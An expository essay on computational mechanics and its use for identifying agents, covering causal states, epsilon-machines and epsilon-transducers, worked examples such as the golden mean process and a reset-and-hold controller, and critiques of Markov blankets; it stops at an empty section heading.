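# Computational mechanics as a way to identify agents and their states

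## Causal states and what identifying an agent requires

Computational mechanics is a theory of how much of a system's past matters to its future. Given a sequence of measurements, one groups together the possible pasts that lead to the same predictions about the future, then uses these groups to build the smallest model that predicts the sequence as well as its entire past does. Physicists developed the theory in the 1980s while working on chaos and turbulence, and have since applied it to cellular automata, magnetic spin systems and dripping taps.

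More recently, some researchers have applied computational mechanics to agents, meaning systems that take in observations and act on their surroundings. To explain what an agent is doing, researchers have to describe its internal state, and they usually have to guess what the possible states are. Computational mechanics derives the states from behaviour alone, with proofs that no other set of states predicts that behaviour better. Whether it also helps to identify an agent in the first place, or to follow one through time, depends on what those proofs establish.

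*The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (Crutchfield, 2017) traces the idea to research on fluid turbulence. Around 1980, physicists suspected that turbulent flow is driven by a "strange attractor", an intricate geometric set in the space of a fluid's possible conditions. They learned to reconstruct the attractor's geometry from a record of the fluid's velocity at a single point. By 1987, researchers could also extract equations of motion from data, but only if they happened to choose the right family of equations, and a failed attempt didn't show them what to try next. Crutchfield and Karl Young got around this problem in 1989 by borrowing from automata theory, which ranks abstract machines by the kind of memory they need. Crutchfield chose the name "computational mechanics" to mark an extension of statistical mechanics to how a system stores and processes information, not to refer to running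 simulations. The construction's optimality seemed evident but was not fully proved for about ten years, until *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) presented a complete set of theorems, including the first proof of uniqueness.

### Processes, histories and prediction

A process is a sequence of random variables $\ldots, X_{-1}, X_0, X_1, \ldots$, one for each time step, with a probability for every finite stretch of values. Each variable takes its value from a fixed set of symbols, and the examples here use only 0 and 1. Two devices with different internal workings count as the same process if they produce every finite stretch of symbols with the same probability.

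One small example will do most of the work. In the golden mean process a 1 always follows a 0, while after a 1 either symbol comes next with probability 1/2. So 110111 can occur and 1001 cannot. Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield (2009), in *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes*, explain the name: the number of permitted sequences of length $L$, divided by the number of length $L-1$, approaches the golden ratio as $L$ grows. (The counts run 2, 3, 5, 8.)

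A process is stationary if its probabilities do not depend on when one starts to observe it. A stationary process is ergodic if it is not a mixture of distinct stationary processes, so that one long record reveals its probabilities. For example, suppose someone picks at random between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, then tosses the chosen coin forever. The resulting process is stationary but not ergodic, because any single record shows the behaviour of only one coin. The theorems below require stationarity. Ergodicity matters when someone has to learn the probabilities from one record.

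A history, written $\overleftarrow{x}$, is everything observed of the process up to the present. In the theory, it extends infinitely far into the past. The future, written $\overrightarrow{X}$, is the sequence of symbols still to come. Predicting means assigning a probability to each possible future given the history, rather than making a single best guess.

Every practical forecaster discards some of the history. One who looks only at the last three symbols, for example, treats all histories with the same last three symbols as a single case. Shalizi and Crutchfield generalise this to any method of forecasting from the past. Each method divides the set of histories into groups, which are its states, and the task is to find the best way to divide them.

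### Causal states and the epsilon-machine

The rule is that two histories are equivalent when they give the same distribution over futures:

$$\overleftarrow{x} \sim \overleftarrow{x}' \quad \text{if and only if} \quad P(\overrightarrow{X} \mid \overleftarrow{x}) = P(\overrightarrow{X} \mid \overleftarrow{x}').$$

A causal state is a set of all the histories that are equivalent to one another in this sense, where "futures" means futures of every length. We can picture sorting the histories in rounds. The first round groups histories that give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The second splits any group whose members give different probabilities for the next two symbols, the third does the same for the next three, and so on. Histories that no round separates belong to the same causal state. A process may have one causal state, several, or infinitely many.

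In the golden mean process, the probability of each symbol depends only on the previous symbol. All histories that end in 1 therefore lead to the same predictions, as do all histories that end in 0. The histories fall into two causal states, A (the last symbol was 1) and B (the last symbol was 0).

The epsilon-machine of a process consists of its causal states and the probabilities of moving between them. The epsilon-machine of the golden mean process has two states, A and B. From A, the process emits a 1 with probability 1/2 and stays in A, or emits a 0 with probability 1/2 and moves to B. From B, it always emits a 1 and returns to A.

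How much memory does such a machine need? The usual measure is the statistical complexity, $C$, which is the entropy of the long-run distribution over causal states. If the process spends a fraction $p_i$ of its time in state $i$, then

$$C = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

bits. Entropy in this sense is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions, well chosen, that one would have to ask to find out which state the process is in.

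### Why no other states do better

Shalizi and Crutchfield compare the causal states with every other way of partitioning the histories. Four of their results, each with a short proof, matter for what follows.

The causal states are sufficient for prediction, meaning that the current state gives as good a forecast as the whole history. All histories in a causal state have the same distribution over futures, so knowing which one occurred would not change the forecast. No grouping of histories can predict better than the full history, because the group is a function of the history and so cannot add information.

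They are also unifilar, which means that the present state and the next symbol fix the next state. Take two histories $\overleftarrow{x}$ and $\overleftarrow{x}'$ from the same state and add the same symbol $s$ to both. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$P(\overrightarrow{X} = \overrightarrow{x} \mid \overleftarrow{x}s) = \frac{P(s \text{ comes next, then } \overrightarrow{x} \mid \overleftarrow{x})}{P(s \text{ comes next} \mid \overleftarrow{x})}.$$

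The numerator and denominator are both probabilities of futures given $\overleftarrow{x}$, and $\overleftarrow{x}'$ gives the same values for both. The two lengthened histories therefore give the same probabilities for everything that can follow, so they belong to the same state. (Shalizi and Crutchfield use the automata theorists' word for this property, "deterministic", which is confusing because the process is random.) Someone who knows the state at one time can keep track of it from then on by reading the symbols.

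Minimality follows from comparing the causal states with a rival grouping that predicts equally well. If one of the rival's groups contained histories from two different causal states, its forecast would be a mixture of two different distributions. A mixture has more entropy than its components have on average, so the rival would predict worse than the causal states. Each of its groups must therefore lie inside a single causal state, apart from histories that have probability zero. The causal state is then a function of the rival's state, and a function of a variable never has more entropy than the variable itself, so the rival needs at least $C$ bits.

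Suppose finally that the rival, with states $R$, needs exactly $C$ bits. Because the causal state $S$ is a function of $R$, the entropies satisfy $H[R] = H[S] + H[R \mid S]$. Both $H[R]$ and $H[S]$ equal $C$, so if $C$ is finite, the last term is zero and the causal state also determines the rival's state. The two groupings are then the same, except possibly for the names of the states and a set of histories with probability zero. This is the uniqueness theorem, and it is why people speak of *the* epsilon-machine of a process.

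These results have two limits. First, they cover only models whose states are functions of the observed history, a condition that *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts* (2026) includes in its definition of statistical complexity. They don't cover models with hidden states that the history does not determine. Second, the causal states are minimal for predicting futures of all lengths, which Shalizi and Crutchfield call "the hardest job". A forecaster who cares only about the next ten symbols can merge histories whose predicted futures first differ at the eleventh, and may need less memory.

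### The golden mean process in numbers

The process enters B whenever it emits a 0 from A, which happens on half of its visits to A. So B has half the weight of A, and the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The statistical complexity follows:

$$C = -\tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}\log_2\tfrac{1}{3} = \log_2 3 - \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.918 \text{ bits}.$$

The entropy rate is the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains when one knows the whole history. The current state predicts the next symbol as well as the history does, so the entropy rate is the average uncertainty over the states, weighted by their probabilities. State A has one bit of uncertainty, because the next symbol is a fair coin toss, and state B has none. The average is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0$, or 0.667 bits per symbol.

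The third quantity is the excess entropy, the mutual information between past and future. It is the number of bits by which knowing the past reduces uncertainty about the future. In this process, the probabilities for each symbol depend only on the symbol before it, so the excess entropy is the reduction in uncertainty about one symbol from knowing the previous one. Without that knowledge, the symbol is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, so the uncertainty is again $\log_2 3 - \tfrac{2}{3}$ bits. Subtracting the entropy rate, which is the uncertainty when the previous symbol is known, leaves $\log_2 3 - \tfrac{4}{3}$, or about 0.252 bits.

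Some published figures for this example are wrong, as the arithmetic above shows. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) gives the entropy rate as 0.918 bits, and *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) equates the past-future mutual information with the statistical complexity. Mahoney and colleagues give the correct values.

A predictor must store 0.918 bits to gain 0.252 bits of information about the future. It needs the stored bits to tell A from B, but the future often doesn't reveal which state the process was in, since either can produce a 1. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the mutual information between past and future can never exceed the statistical complexity, and here the gap is 2/3 of a bit. Mutual information alone would therefore underestimate how much information the process stores.

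Two other predictors illustrate the minimality of the causal states. A predictor that uses the last two symbols has three states (11, 01 and 10), each occupied a third of the time, so it stores 1.585 bits but predicts no better than the causal states do. If a predictor has no memory, it stores zero bits, but the uncertainty about each symbol rises from 0.667 to 0.918 bits.

In the golden mean process the last symbol determines the state, but this is not true of processes in general. In the even process, another standard example, 1s come in unbroken runs of even length with 0s in between. Its two causal states are "between pairs" and "halfway through a pair" of 1s. From the first, it emits either a 0 or the first 1 of a new pair, each with probability 1/2; from the second, it always emits the 1 that completes the pair. After a long run of 1s an observer has to count back to the last 0 to know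 the state, and no fixed window of recent symbols is always long enough. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues, 2010) calls an observer synchronised once the observations determine the state exactly. Any single symbol is enough for the golden mean process, but the even process requires a 0, and until one appears, even an observer who has the correct epsilon-machine does not know which state the process is in.

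| Process | Causal states | Statistical complexity (bits) | Entropy rate (bits per symbol) | Past-future mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternating 0s and 1s | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Golden mean | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.252 |
| Even | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.918 |

The fair coin is as unpredictable as a two-symbol process can be, and it has no structure at all on this measure.

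### What "causal" means here

Shalizi and Crutchfield call these states "causal", but write that causality enters their work "only in an extremely weak sense". They start from David Hume's view that one kind of event causes another if the second always follows the first, and loosen it so that a cause need only have a definite probability distribution over what follows. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore conclude that the name is partly justified because, given the present causal state, the earlier past makes no further difference to the future. Philosophers and statisticians have long treated this property, called "screening off", as essential to causation.

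A causal state can predict an event without identifying its cause. Suppose a hidden timer goes off at irregular intervals. One second later it flashes a lamp, and one second after that it rings a bell. The bulb sometimes fails, but the bell still rings. An observer who records only the lamp and the bell will find that a bell follows every flash, so histories that end in a flash belong to a causal state that predicts a bell. Yet unscrewing the bulb would not silence the bell, because the timer rings it. If the observer also records the timer, its signal alone predicts the bell, and histories that differ only in whether the lamp flashed fall into the same state as far as the bell is concerned.

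Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) state in *Causal blankets* that causal states are guaranteed to support counterfactual claims, or claims about what would have happened otherwise, only if the system is fully observed. Under partial observation, they are causal in the economist Clive Granger's sense, in which a cause is something that improves prediction. For example, "The robot turned because it was in its returning state" suggests that changing the robot's state would have changed the turn. An epsilon-machine built from a partial record supports predicting the turn, but doesn't establish whether changing the state would have changed it.

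### Five questions about an agent

Take a robot vacuum cleaner at work in a flat. To identify it as an agent is to answer five different questions.

1. Which variables belong to it? The wheels and the battery, surely. The charging dock is less obvious, and so is a map of the flat that sits on the manufacturer's server.
2. What state is it in? It may be cleaning, or stuck, or on its way back to charge, and it will treat the same patch of carpet differently in each case.
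3. Is it the same agent later? The manufacturer may replace its software overnight.
4. Which individual is it? The neighbours may own the same model with the same software.
5. Is it an agent at all? A dishwasher also works through a series of states, and few people would call it an agent.

The theorems identify only the agent's state. Given the process, there is one best set of states for prediction, and unifilarity lets an observer track the current state symbol by symbol.

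The theorems assume sameness over time rather than prove it. A stationary process has the same probabilities at all times, so its epsilon-machine cannot change. Shalizi and Moore assume only that a given history leads to the same forecast whenever it occurs. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) relies on the same stability to pool data from different times, and where the long-term dynamics drift, it assumes the stability holds over a short window. If the software update changes how the vacuum cleaner behaves, the assumption fails, and the theorems don't determine whether the owner now has a different agent or the same one with new habits.

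The definition of a process already does not distinguish between individuals. If two machines in different flats produce every sequence with the same probabilities, they count as one process and have the same epsilon-machine. Under the uniqueness theorem, a process has only one such model, but no corresponding theorem identifies a particular machine from the model.

Having causal states is no evidence for or against something being an agent, since every stationary process has them, even a series of coin flips, which has one. *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts* reconstructs epsilon-machines from the timing of radio flashes from deep space, and this doesn't require assuming that the sources have goals. A high statistical complexity would not help much either, because it measures memory, and many things with memory have no goals.

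The theorems assume that someone has already chosen which variables belong to the agent. Shalizi and Crutchfield start from a process whose exact probabilities are known. Shalizi and Moore say explicitly that a unique best partition exists only after the observer has chosen what to measure. This choice matters even for a process as simple as the golden mean process. If the observer records only every second symbol, a 0 can follow a 0, which never happens in the full sequence. The entropy rate rises to 0.874 bits per recorded symbol, and the past-future mutual information drops to 0.044 bits. The full and subsampled processes have different epsilon-machines, each correct for its own process.

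Work on agents starts from a choice of the same kind. Rosas and colleagues assume a system already divided into two interacting parts. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) begins with an interface, made up of a set of actions and a set of observations, and then defines predictive models of the agent, the environment and the two together. The theorems above concern a process that runs by itself and must be extended to cover a system with inputs. For the vacuum cleaner, someone has to decide that bumps against the furniture are observations and wheel commands are actions before there is a process the theorems can apply to.

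## The agent as a channel from observations to actions

A robot vacuum cleaner's next wheel command depends on what it has just bumped into. An epsilon-machine built from the wheel commands alone would have states that mix the cleaner's memory with the layout of the flat, so moving the sofa would change them. To describe only the cleaner, we need a model of how it responds to any sequence of observations. For now, we assume that its signals have already been divided into observations and actions.

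### The epsilon-transducer

A channel is a rule that gives the probabilities of an output sequence for each input sequence. An agent is a channel in this sense, with observations as its inputs and actions as its outputs. In *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, Nix Barnett and James Crutchfield extend causal states to channels. A history now contains past inputs as well as past outputs. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for the future outputs under every future input sequence $x$:

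$$h \sim h' \quad \text{if and only if} \quad P(Y_{t:} \mid X_{t:} = x,\, h) = P(Y_{t:} \mid X_{t:} = x,\, h') \ \text{ for every } x.$$

Here $X_{t:}$ stands for the inputs from time $t$ onwards, and $Y_{t:}$ for the outputs. The sets of equivalent histories are the channel's causal states. The current state and input together determine the probability of emitting a given output and moving to a given next state. The states and these probabilities make up the epsilon-transducer. It is unifilar, meaning that the current state, input and output determine the next state, and it is the unique smallest unifilar model of the channel. The construction requires a stationary channel whose outputs don't depend on future inputs.

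A device that outputs whatever it received one step earlier has two causal states, "the last input was 0" and "the last input was 1". If its inputs are fair coin flips, so are its outputs, and the epsilon-machine of the outputs alone has a single state. We can then detect the device's memory only by looking at inputs and outputs together.

Statistical complexity doesn't carry over as simply, because the inputs affect how often the channel is in each state, even though they don't change the set of states. The delay device's statistical complexity is one bit when the inputs are fair coin flips, but 0.469 bits when nine inputs in ten are 0.

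The phrase "for every $x$" covers input sequences that nobody ever supplies, so the definition can separate two histories because of a difference that is never observed.

### Three models of one interaction

The flat is also a channel, since it turns the cleaner's actions into observations. Agent and environment form a loop in which each one's outputs are the other's inputs. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Manuel Baltieri and colleagues define three models on the same record of such a loop. At each step, the agent acts and then the environment returns an observation, so the observation $O_t$ can affect the action $A_{t+1}$ but not $A_t$. The history $h$ consists of all actions and observations before time $t$.

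The environment model predicts observations from actions. Two histories belong to the same environment state if

$$P(O_{t:} \mid A_{t:},\, h) = P(O_{t:} \mid A_{t:},\, h')$$

for every sequence of future actions. The agent model predicts actions from observations, and two histories belong to the same agent state if

$$P(A_{t+1:} \mid O_{t:},\, h) = P(A_{t+1:} \mid O_{t:},\, h')$$

for every sequence of future observations. The joint model has no inputs. It is the ordinary epsilon-machine of the process whose symbols are action-observation pairs, and its states group histories by

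$$P((A,O)_{t:} \mid h) = P((A,O)_{t:} \mid h').$$

The three sets of states need not coincide, and the joint states need not be pairs of one environment state and one agent state, because a difference between two histories can matter for one prediction and not for another. Suppose the vacuum cleaner follows a fixed timetable and ignores its sensors. Its agent states then depend on its place in the timetable, regardless of where the furniture is. The environment states depend on where the cleaner is, and they leave out the timetable because the environment model takes the actions as given.

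Timing can also cause a mismatch. An agent might copy its latest observation in an environment that returns fair coin flips whatever the agent does. The environment then has one state, and so does the agent, because the observations from time $t$ onwards fix all the actions from $t+1$ onwards. This agent is the delay device again, with one state fewer because the predicted outputs start one step later. But the joint process has two causal states, because the action at time $t$ copies an observation that is already in the history. So the joint process can have more states than there are pairs of environment and agent states. Baltieri and colleagues need extra assumptions to prove that it has no more states than pairs, chiefly that the pair of states is enough to predict the joint future.

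### Reset and hold

In the main example, the environment contains a hidden bit. The agent can take action 0, which resets the bit to the outcome of a fair coin toss, or action 1, which leaves it unchanged. The environment then returns a noisy reading of the bit. The example allows any error rate between 0 and 1/2, and the numbers below are for a rate of 1/10.

An observer of the record can compute a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states given the history. Here it is a single number $p$, the probability that the bit is 1. Just after a reset, before the reading arrives, $p$ is 1/2, so the odds that the bit is 1 are even. A correct reading is nine times as likely as an error, so each reading of 1 multiplies the odds by 9 and each reading of 0 divides them by 9. If $d$ is the number of 1s minus the number of 0s since the last reset, including the reading that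 came with the reset, the odds are $9^d$ to 1.

If the agent holds, the next reading is 1 with probability $0.1 + 0.8p$, which is 0.82 when $d=1$, about 0.890 when $d=2$ and about 0.899 when $d=3$. These probabilities get closer together but are never equal, so two histories with different values of $d$ lead to different environment states. Since an agent could hold for any length of time, $d$ can be any whole number, and the environment has infinitely many causal states.

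Now connect this environment to a simple controller with three modes:

- In mode $\alpha$ it resets, then always moves to $\beta$.
- In mode $\beta$ it holds, then moves to $\gamma$ if the reading is 1 and back to $\alpha$ if it is 0.
- In mode $\gamma$ it holds once more, then returns to $\alpha$.

The three modes are also the controller's causal states. Whatever the present reading, the controller holds in $\alpha$ and resets in $\gamma$. In $\beta$, the reading determines whether it holds or resets.

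The joint process has five causal states. One is mode $\alpha$, where the belief about the bit makes no difference because the controller is about to reset it. Mode $\beta$ has two states, with $p$ equal to 0.9 or 0.1 depending on the reading after the reset. Mode $\gamma$ has the other two. If both readings were 1, $p$ is about 0.988. If the first was 0 and the second 1, the readings cancel out and $p$ returns to 1/2.

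Counting by hand shows that only nine combinations of mode and $d$ occur under this controller, with $d$ always between −2 and 3. Five of them have mode $\alpha$, with $d$ equal to −2, −1, 0, 1 or 3. These five are different environment states because an agent that held there would get readings with different probabilities in each. This controller never holds there, so the joint process merges all five into one state and keeps the other four separate.

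In the long run the joint process has a statistical complexity of about 2.06 bits. The controller's modes account for 1.52 of these, and the rest is information about the hidden bit.

### Predicting by tests

This environment has infinitely many states, but all the predictions in it depend on the one number $p$. Predictive state representations, a type of model from reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward), can exploit this. They describe a history by its predicted results for a set of tests. A test consists of some actions and some observations, and its result is the probability of getting those observations if the actions are carried out. Baltieri and colleagues note that two histories are in the same environment state exactly when they agree on all possible tests.

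In practice, one looks for a few core tests whose results determine all the others. In the reset-and-hold environment, a single test is enough, which is to hold once and check whether the reading is 1. The probability of a 1 is $0.1 + 0.8p$, so it gives $p$, which determines the results of all other tests. The same idea works for agents with the roles reversed. A test then fixes a sequence of observations and gives the probability that a certain sequence of actions follows.

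In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) use epsilon-transducers to design simulated worlds for testing AI agents before release. They argue that a simulation doesn't have to copy the inner workings of the real environment, as long as it reproduces the probabilities of outcomes given actions. Many mechanisms can do that, including one that stores the entire history. They prove that if an agent could calculate a model's state in real time, merging the states that behave alike reduces that model to the epsilon-transducer.

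Their simulations have to work for any agent placed in them, so they must reproduce the environment's response to every sequence of actions. A simulation that reproduced only what happens under the reset-and-hold controller would work perfectly for that controller, but it wouldn't specify what happens when another agent holds three times in a row.

### Keeping only what the coupled system can do

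For some purposes the narrower model is the right one. Baltieri and colleagues define it by a step they call support restriction, which keeps only the continuations that the coupled system can produce. At a given history, an action counts as possible if the joint process takes it with a probability above zero. For a possible action $a$, the restricted environment returns observation $o$ with the ordinary conditional probability

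$$P(o \mid a, h) = \frac{P(a, o \mid h)}{\sum_{o'} P(a, o' \mid h)},$$

where every term on the right comes from the joint process. For an impossible action the sum is zero and the fraction is undefined. The restricted environment then returns a failure symbol, and goes on returning it for ever. All histories that contain the symbol belong to one extra state, the sink.

The main theorem is that the ordinary states of the restricted environment, all except the sink, are functions of the joint causal states. If two histories are in the same joint state, $P(a,o \mid h)$ is the same for both, for every action and observation. They therefore have the same possible actions and, after each action, the same probabilities for the next observation. If both histories are extended by the same action and observation, the longer histories are again in the same joint state because the joint model is unifilar.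 The argument therefore applies to the next step, and by induction to every finite continuation, so the two histories must be in the same restricted state. The restricted environment thus has at most one more state than the joint process. The joint model also determines its transition probabilities, and so determines the restricted environment completely. The same result holds for agents, with the roles of actions and observations swapped.

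| Model in the reset-and-hold example | Causal states |
|---|---|
| Environment | infinitely many |
| Agent | 3 |
| Joint process | 5 |
| Restricted environment | 6, including the sink |
| Restricted agent | 4, including the sink |

The restricted agent keeps all three modes because the readings are noisy. Any sequence of readings has some chance of occurring, so the environment can bring out every behaviour of the controller.

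Restriction can add states as well as remove them. Baltieri and colleagues describe restricted models as simpler in general, which is true of their example but not of every case. An environment that returns fair coin flips whatever the agent does has a single state. If the agent strictly alternates between actions 0 and 1, the restricted environment has two ordinary states, one for each action that can come next, and a sink. The extra states describe the agent's schedule. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the reset-and-hold example, where the single environment state $d=0$ corresponds to two restricted states, one in mode $\alpha$ and one in mode $\gamma$.

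A restricted model therefore describes the agent in a particular environment, and it can change if the environment does. Identifying the states of the vacuum cleaner itself, rather than those of the cleaner in this flat, requires the unrestricted agent model.

### An agent that latches

It is difficult to recover all of that unrestricted model from a record of behaviour, even for an invented agent much simpler than the controller. This agent outputs 0 until it first observes a 1, and then outputs 1 for ever.

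The latching agent, which outputs 0 until it observes a 1 and outputs 1 from then on, has two causal states as a channel, "no 1 yet" and "latched". If all future observations are 0, it outputs only 0s from the first state and only 1s from the second. In an environment that never emits a 1, its observations and actions are all 0s. The joint process then has one causal state, and so does the restricted agent, apart from the sink. An agent that always outputs 0 has only one causal state as a channel but produces the same record, so the two agents can't be distinguished even with an infinitely long record from this environment.

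A record of behaviour in one environment can therefore determine the states of the restricted agent, but not those of the agent itself, because it does not show how the agent would respond to inputs the environment never produces. For example, a vacuum cleaner may have a state in which it backs away from an edge, but its behaviour in a flat without stairs would not show whether it has this state.

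One remedy is to change the environment or choose the agent's observations directly. Showing the agent a single 1 is enough to distinguish between these two candidates. But other agents latch only after ten 1s in a row, or after a thousand. For any experiment of fixed length, there is an agent that would respond differently just after the experiment ends. Ruling out all such agents requires assuming some limit on the number of states.

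A noisier environment doesn't always help either. Suppose each observation is 1 with probability 1/10. The agent then has a 12 per cent chance of still being unlatched after 20 steps, and about half a per cent after 50. A researcher who arrives later will almost certainly see an agent that always outputs 1. Assuming stationarity makes this problem unavoidable, because in a stationary process that has been running for ever, the first 1 came long ago and the state "no 1 yet" has probability zero. To see both states, the researcher has to watch the agent from the start or restart it. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) presents a related formalism that generally requires neither stationarity nor the smallest model, and treats the counterparts of causal states as objects in their own right.

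### Putting minimal models together

Ideally, combining the smallest possible epsilon-transducers for an agent and its environment would give the smallest model of the whole. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind for channels without feedback. The paper's larger aim is to split a complicated model into smaller ones, which requires knowing what happens when the parts are put back together.

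In the composition, one transducer, T, turns inputs $X$ into outputs $Y$, and a second, U, receives both $X$ and $Y$ and produces $Z$. The composite's state is the pair of their states, and its transition probabilities are the products of theirs. Boyd and colleagues claim that if T and U are epsilon-transducers, the composite is the epsilon-transducer of the channel from $X$ to $Y$ and $Z$ together.

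For this to be true, two histories that give the same probabilities for future $Y$ and $Z$ must have the same pair of states. The proof first sums over $Z$, which shows that the two histories agree about future $Y$ and so have the same state in T. It then uses the factorisation

$$P(y, z \mid x, h) = P(z \mid y, x, h)\, P(y \mid x, h)$$

and divides by the last factor to show that the histories agree about $Z$ given $Y$, and so have the same state in U.

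The division is valid only if $P(y \mid x, h)$ is not zero. Suppose U can receive a 0, a 1 or a third symbol, "ask". It remembers the last 0 or 1 it received and outputs it when it receives "ask". On any other input it outputs 0. U has two causal states, one for each remembered symbol. Suppose also that T tosses a fair coin at every step and sends U the result, so it never sends "ask". T has one state. Together they produce a series of coin tosses and a series of 0s, for which one causal state is enough, yet the composite has two and spends half its time in each. The theorem needs a further condition, for example that T can emit any sequence of outputs after any history, whatever its inputs. The division is then always valid and the proof holds.

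Although Boyd and colleagues leave feedback for future work, the same condition explains the reset-and-hold example, where the nine pairs of states shrink to five because a controller in mode $\alpha$ cannot hold. Suppose instead that the controller took the other action by mistake once in a thousand steps. Every sequence of actions and readings would then have some chance of occurring, so the joint process would determine how each side responds to everything the other could do. Two histories in the same joint state would have to share both an environment state and an agent state, so no pairs would merge. Runs of holds of any length would also sometimes occur, so the joint process would have infinitely many causal states instead of five. Mistakes this rare would be hard to notice in a short record.

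The method for taking models apart has more trouble with feedback. It relies on acausality, which is the mutual information between past outputs and future inputs, given the past inputs, summed over all times. If acausality is zero, one can treat the outputs as the product of a transducer that the inputs drive. The method looks for the smallest group of variables that the rest could drive in this way, splits it off, and repeats. Boyd and colleagues apply a version of the method, for cases where the hidden states are also known, to the example of a Mars rover. The camera images split off first, since the motor commands affect them only through the rover's position. The weather is also a separate module. The battery and the heating stay together, because the heater drains the battery and the temperature affects how well the battery works.

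An agent and its environment usually resemble the battery and the heating. The agent's observations affect its later actions, so past observations carry information about future actions. Past actions also carry information about future observations. Acausality is therefore above zero in both directions, and the method leaves agent and environment as one block.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extend composition to loops in *Beliefs in feedback*. They model two interacting agents jointly as a hidden Markov model, in which unobserved states emit the observed symbols. Each hidden state combines the agents' states and the latest action. They claim only that this is a model of the joint process, not that it is the smallest one, so their result is compatible with the merging in the reset-and-hold example.

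In this model, if an observer's beliefs about the two agents are independent at the start, they remain independent as the record grows, even though each agent responds to the other. The observer can therefore update two small belief states instead of one large one. If one agent has two hidden states and the other has three modes and two actions, the observer needs 6 numbers rather than 11.

Ehrlich and colleagues also trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to predict the joint record of two such agents. The network learned to track the two agents separately, although it was trained only on their combined behaviour. A linear function of its internal activations recovered each agent's belief state almost perfectly ($R^2$ of at least 0.992). Changing the activations for one agent's belief to match a different history shifted the network's predictions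 about 98 per cent of the way to the correct ones for that history, though this worked less well for some other processes.

A process can allow such a split without containing two agents. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint process of two variables can arise from two transducers in feedback. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole record is a product of factors, each giving the probability of one symbol given the symbols before it. One transducer takes the factors for its own variable, the other takes the rest, and each stores as much of the record as it needs. The golden mean process, which few people would describe as two agents interacting, splits in this way if we call every other symbol an action and the ones in between observations. Each transducer then outputs a 1 after receiving a 0 and tosses a coin to choose its output after receiving a 1, so neither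 needs any memory.

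## The boundary between an agent and its environment

So far, the vacuum cleaner's signals have already been divided into observations and actions. Suppose instead that we have only a list of variables, such as the battery's charge, the speed of the wheels, the position of the sofa and the dirt on the carpet, and someone proposes a boundary that divides them into two groups. Computational mechanics can describe what passes across that boundary. Researchers developed this approach in response to problems with an older idea, the Markov blanket.

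### Markov blankets

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show how variables depend on one another. A variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children, and its children's other parents. Given the values of all these, the rest of the network provides no further information about the variable. The blanket includes the other parents because two possible causes of an event become informative about each other once we know that the event happened. For example, if either a sofa or a cat could have triggered a robot's bumper, and the sofa is nowhere near, the cat probably triggered it.

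Researchers later applied the idea to whole organisms as part of the free energy principle, a theory of how living things keep themselves distinct from their surroundings by sensing and acting. In *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics*, Parr, Da Costa and Friston (2020) divide a system into internal states $M$, external states $E$, and a blanket between them made up of sensory states $S$ and active states $A$. The internal and external states must be independent given the blanket:

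$$P(e, m \mid s, a) = P(e \mid s, a)\, P(m \mid s, a).$$

All four variables refer to the same moment, and the probabilities are those of the system's steady state. A brain's blanket consists of sensory receptors and muscles, and a bacterium's consists of the cell membrane and protein filaments called actin. *Markov blankets in the brain* uses "sensory" and "active" only as names for statistical constructs, which is why they can apply to a single cell.

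Rosas and colleagues object that the condition is symmetric. Exchanging $e$ and $m$ leaves the equation the same, so it can't establish which of the two is internal. It also can't establish the direction of any influence, because it relates variables at a single moment. The direction matters because a sensory state should affect the internal states without being directly affected by them. Supporters of the free energy principle have added equations of motion that specify which variables affect which, but in general neither these equations nor the blanket condition implies the other.

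They also object that the condition rules out some ordinary memories. If $M$ and $E$ are independent given the blanket, everything they have in common must show up in the blanket at that moment, which means that

$$I(M; E) \le I(M; S, A),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Suppose the sofa is equally likely to stand on the left or the right of the room, and the cleaner recorded which side when it bumped into it. Now the cleaner is crossing the middle of the room. Its bumper is silent and its wheels are driving straight ahead, as they would be wherever the sofa was. The cleaner's memory and the sofa's position share one bit of information, but the memory shares none with the blanket. The inequality would require 1 to be no greater than 0.

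One reply, which *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) presents as an intuitive argument, is that memory may be stored in variables that change slowly. Over a short period we can treat these as fixed, and the fast variables can satisfy the blanket condition. Over a longer period the slow variables change in response to the fast ones, which amounts to learning. But this argument lets the condition hold only for the fast variables. The record of the sofa's position is still inside the cleaner and correlated with the sofa, so the condition fails for the whole system.

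Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) suggest a different repair in *Embracing sensorimotor history*. They argue that there is rarely reason to expect independence given only the present sensory and active states, but that under mild assumptions it holds given their whole history. The history of the cleaner's signals includes the bump, and someone who knows about the bump learns nothing more about the sofa from the cleaner's memory. Ehrlich and colleagues rely on the same kind of independence when they update beliefs about two agents separately. The causal blanket also replaces the present with the past, but it keeps only the part of the past that helps predict what happens next.

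### Building a causal blanket

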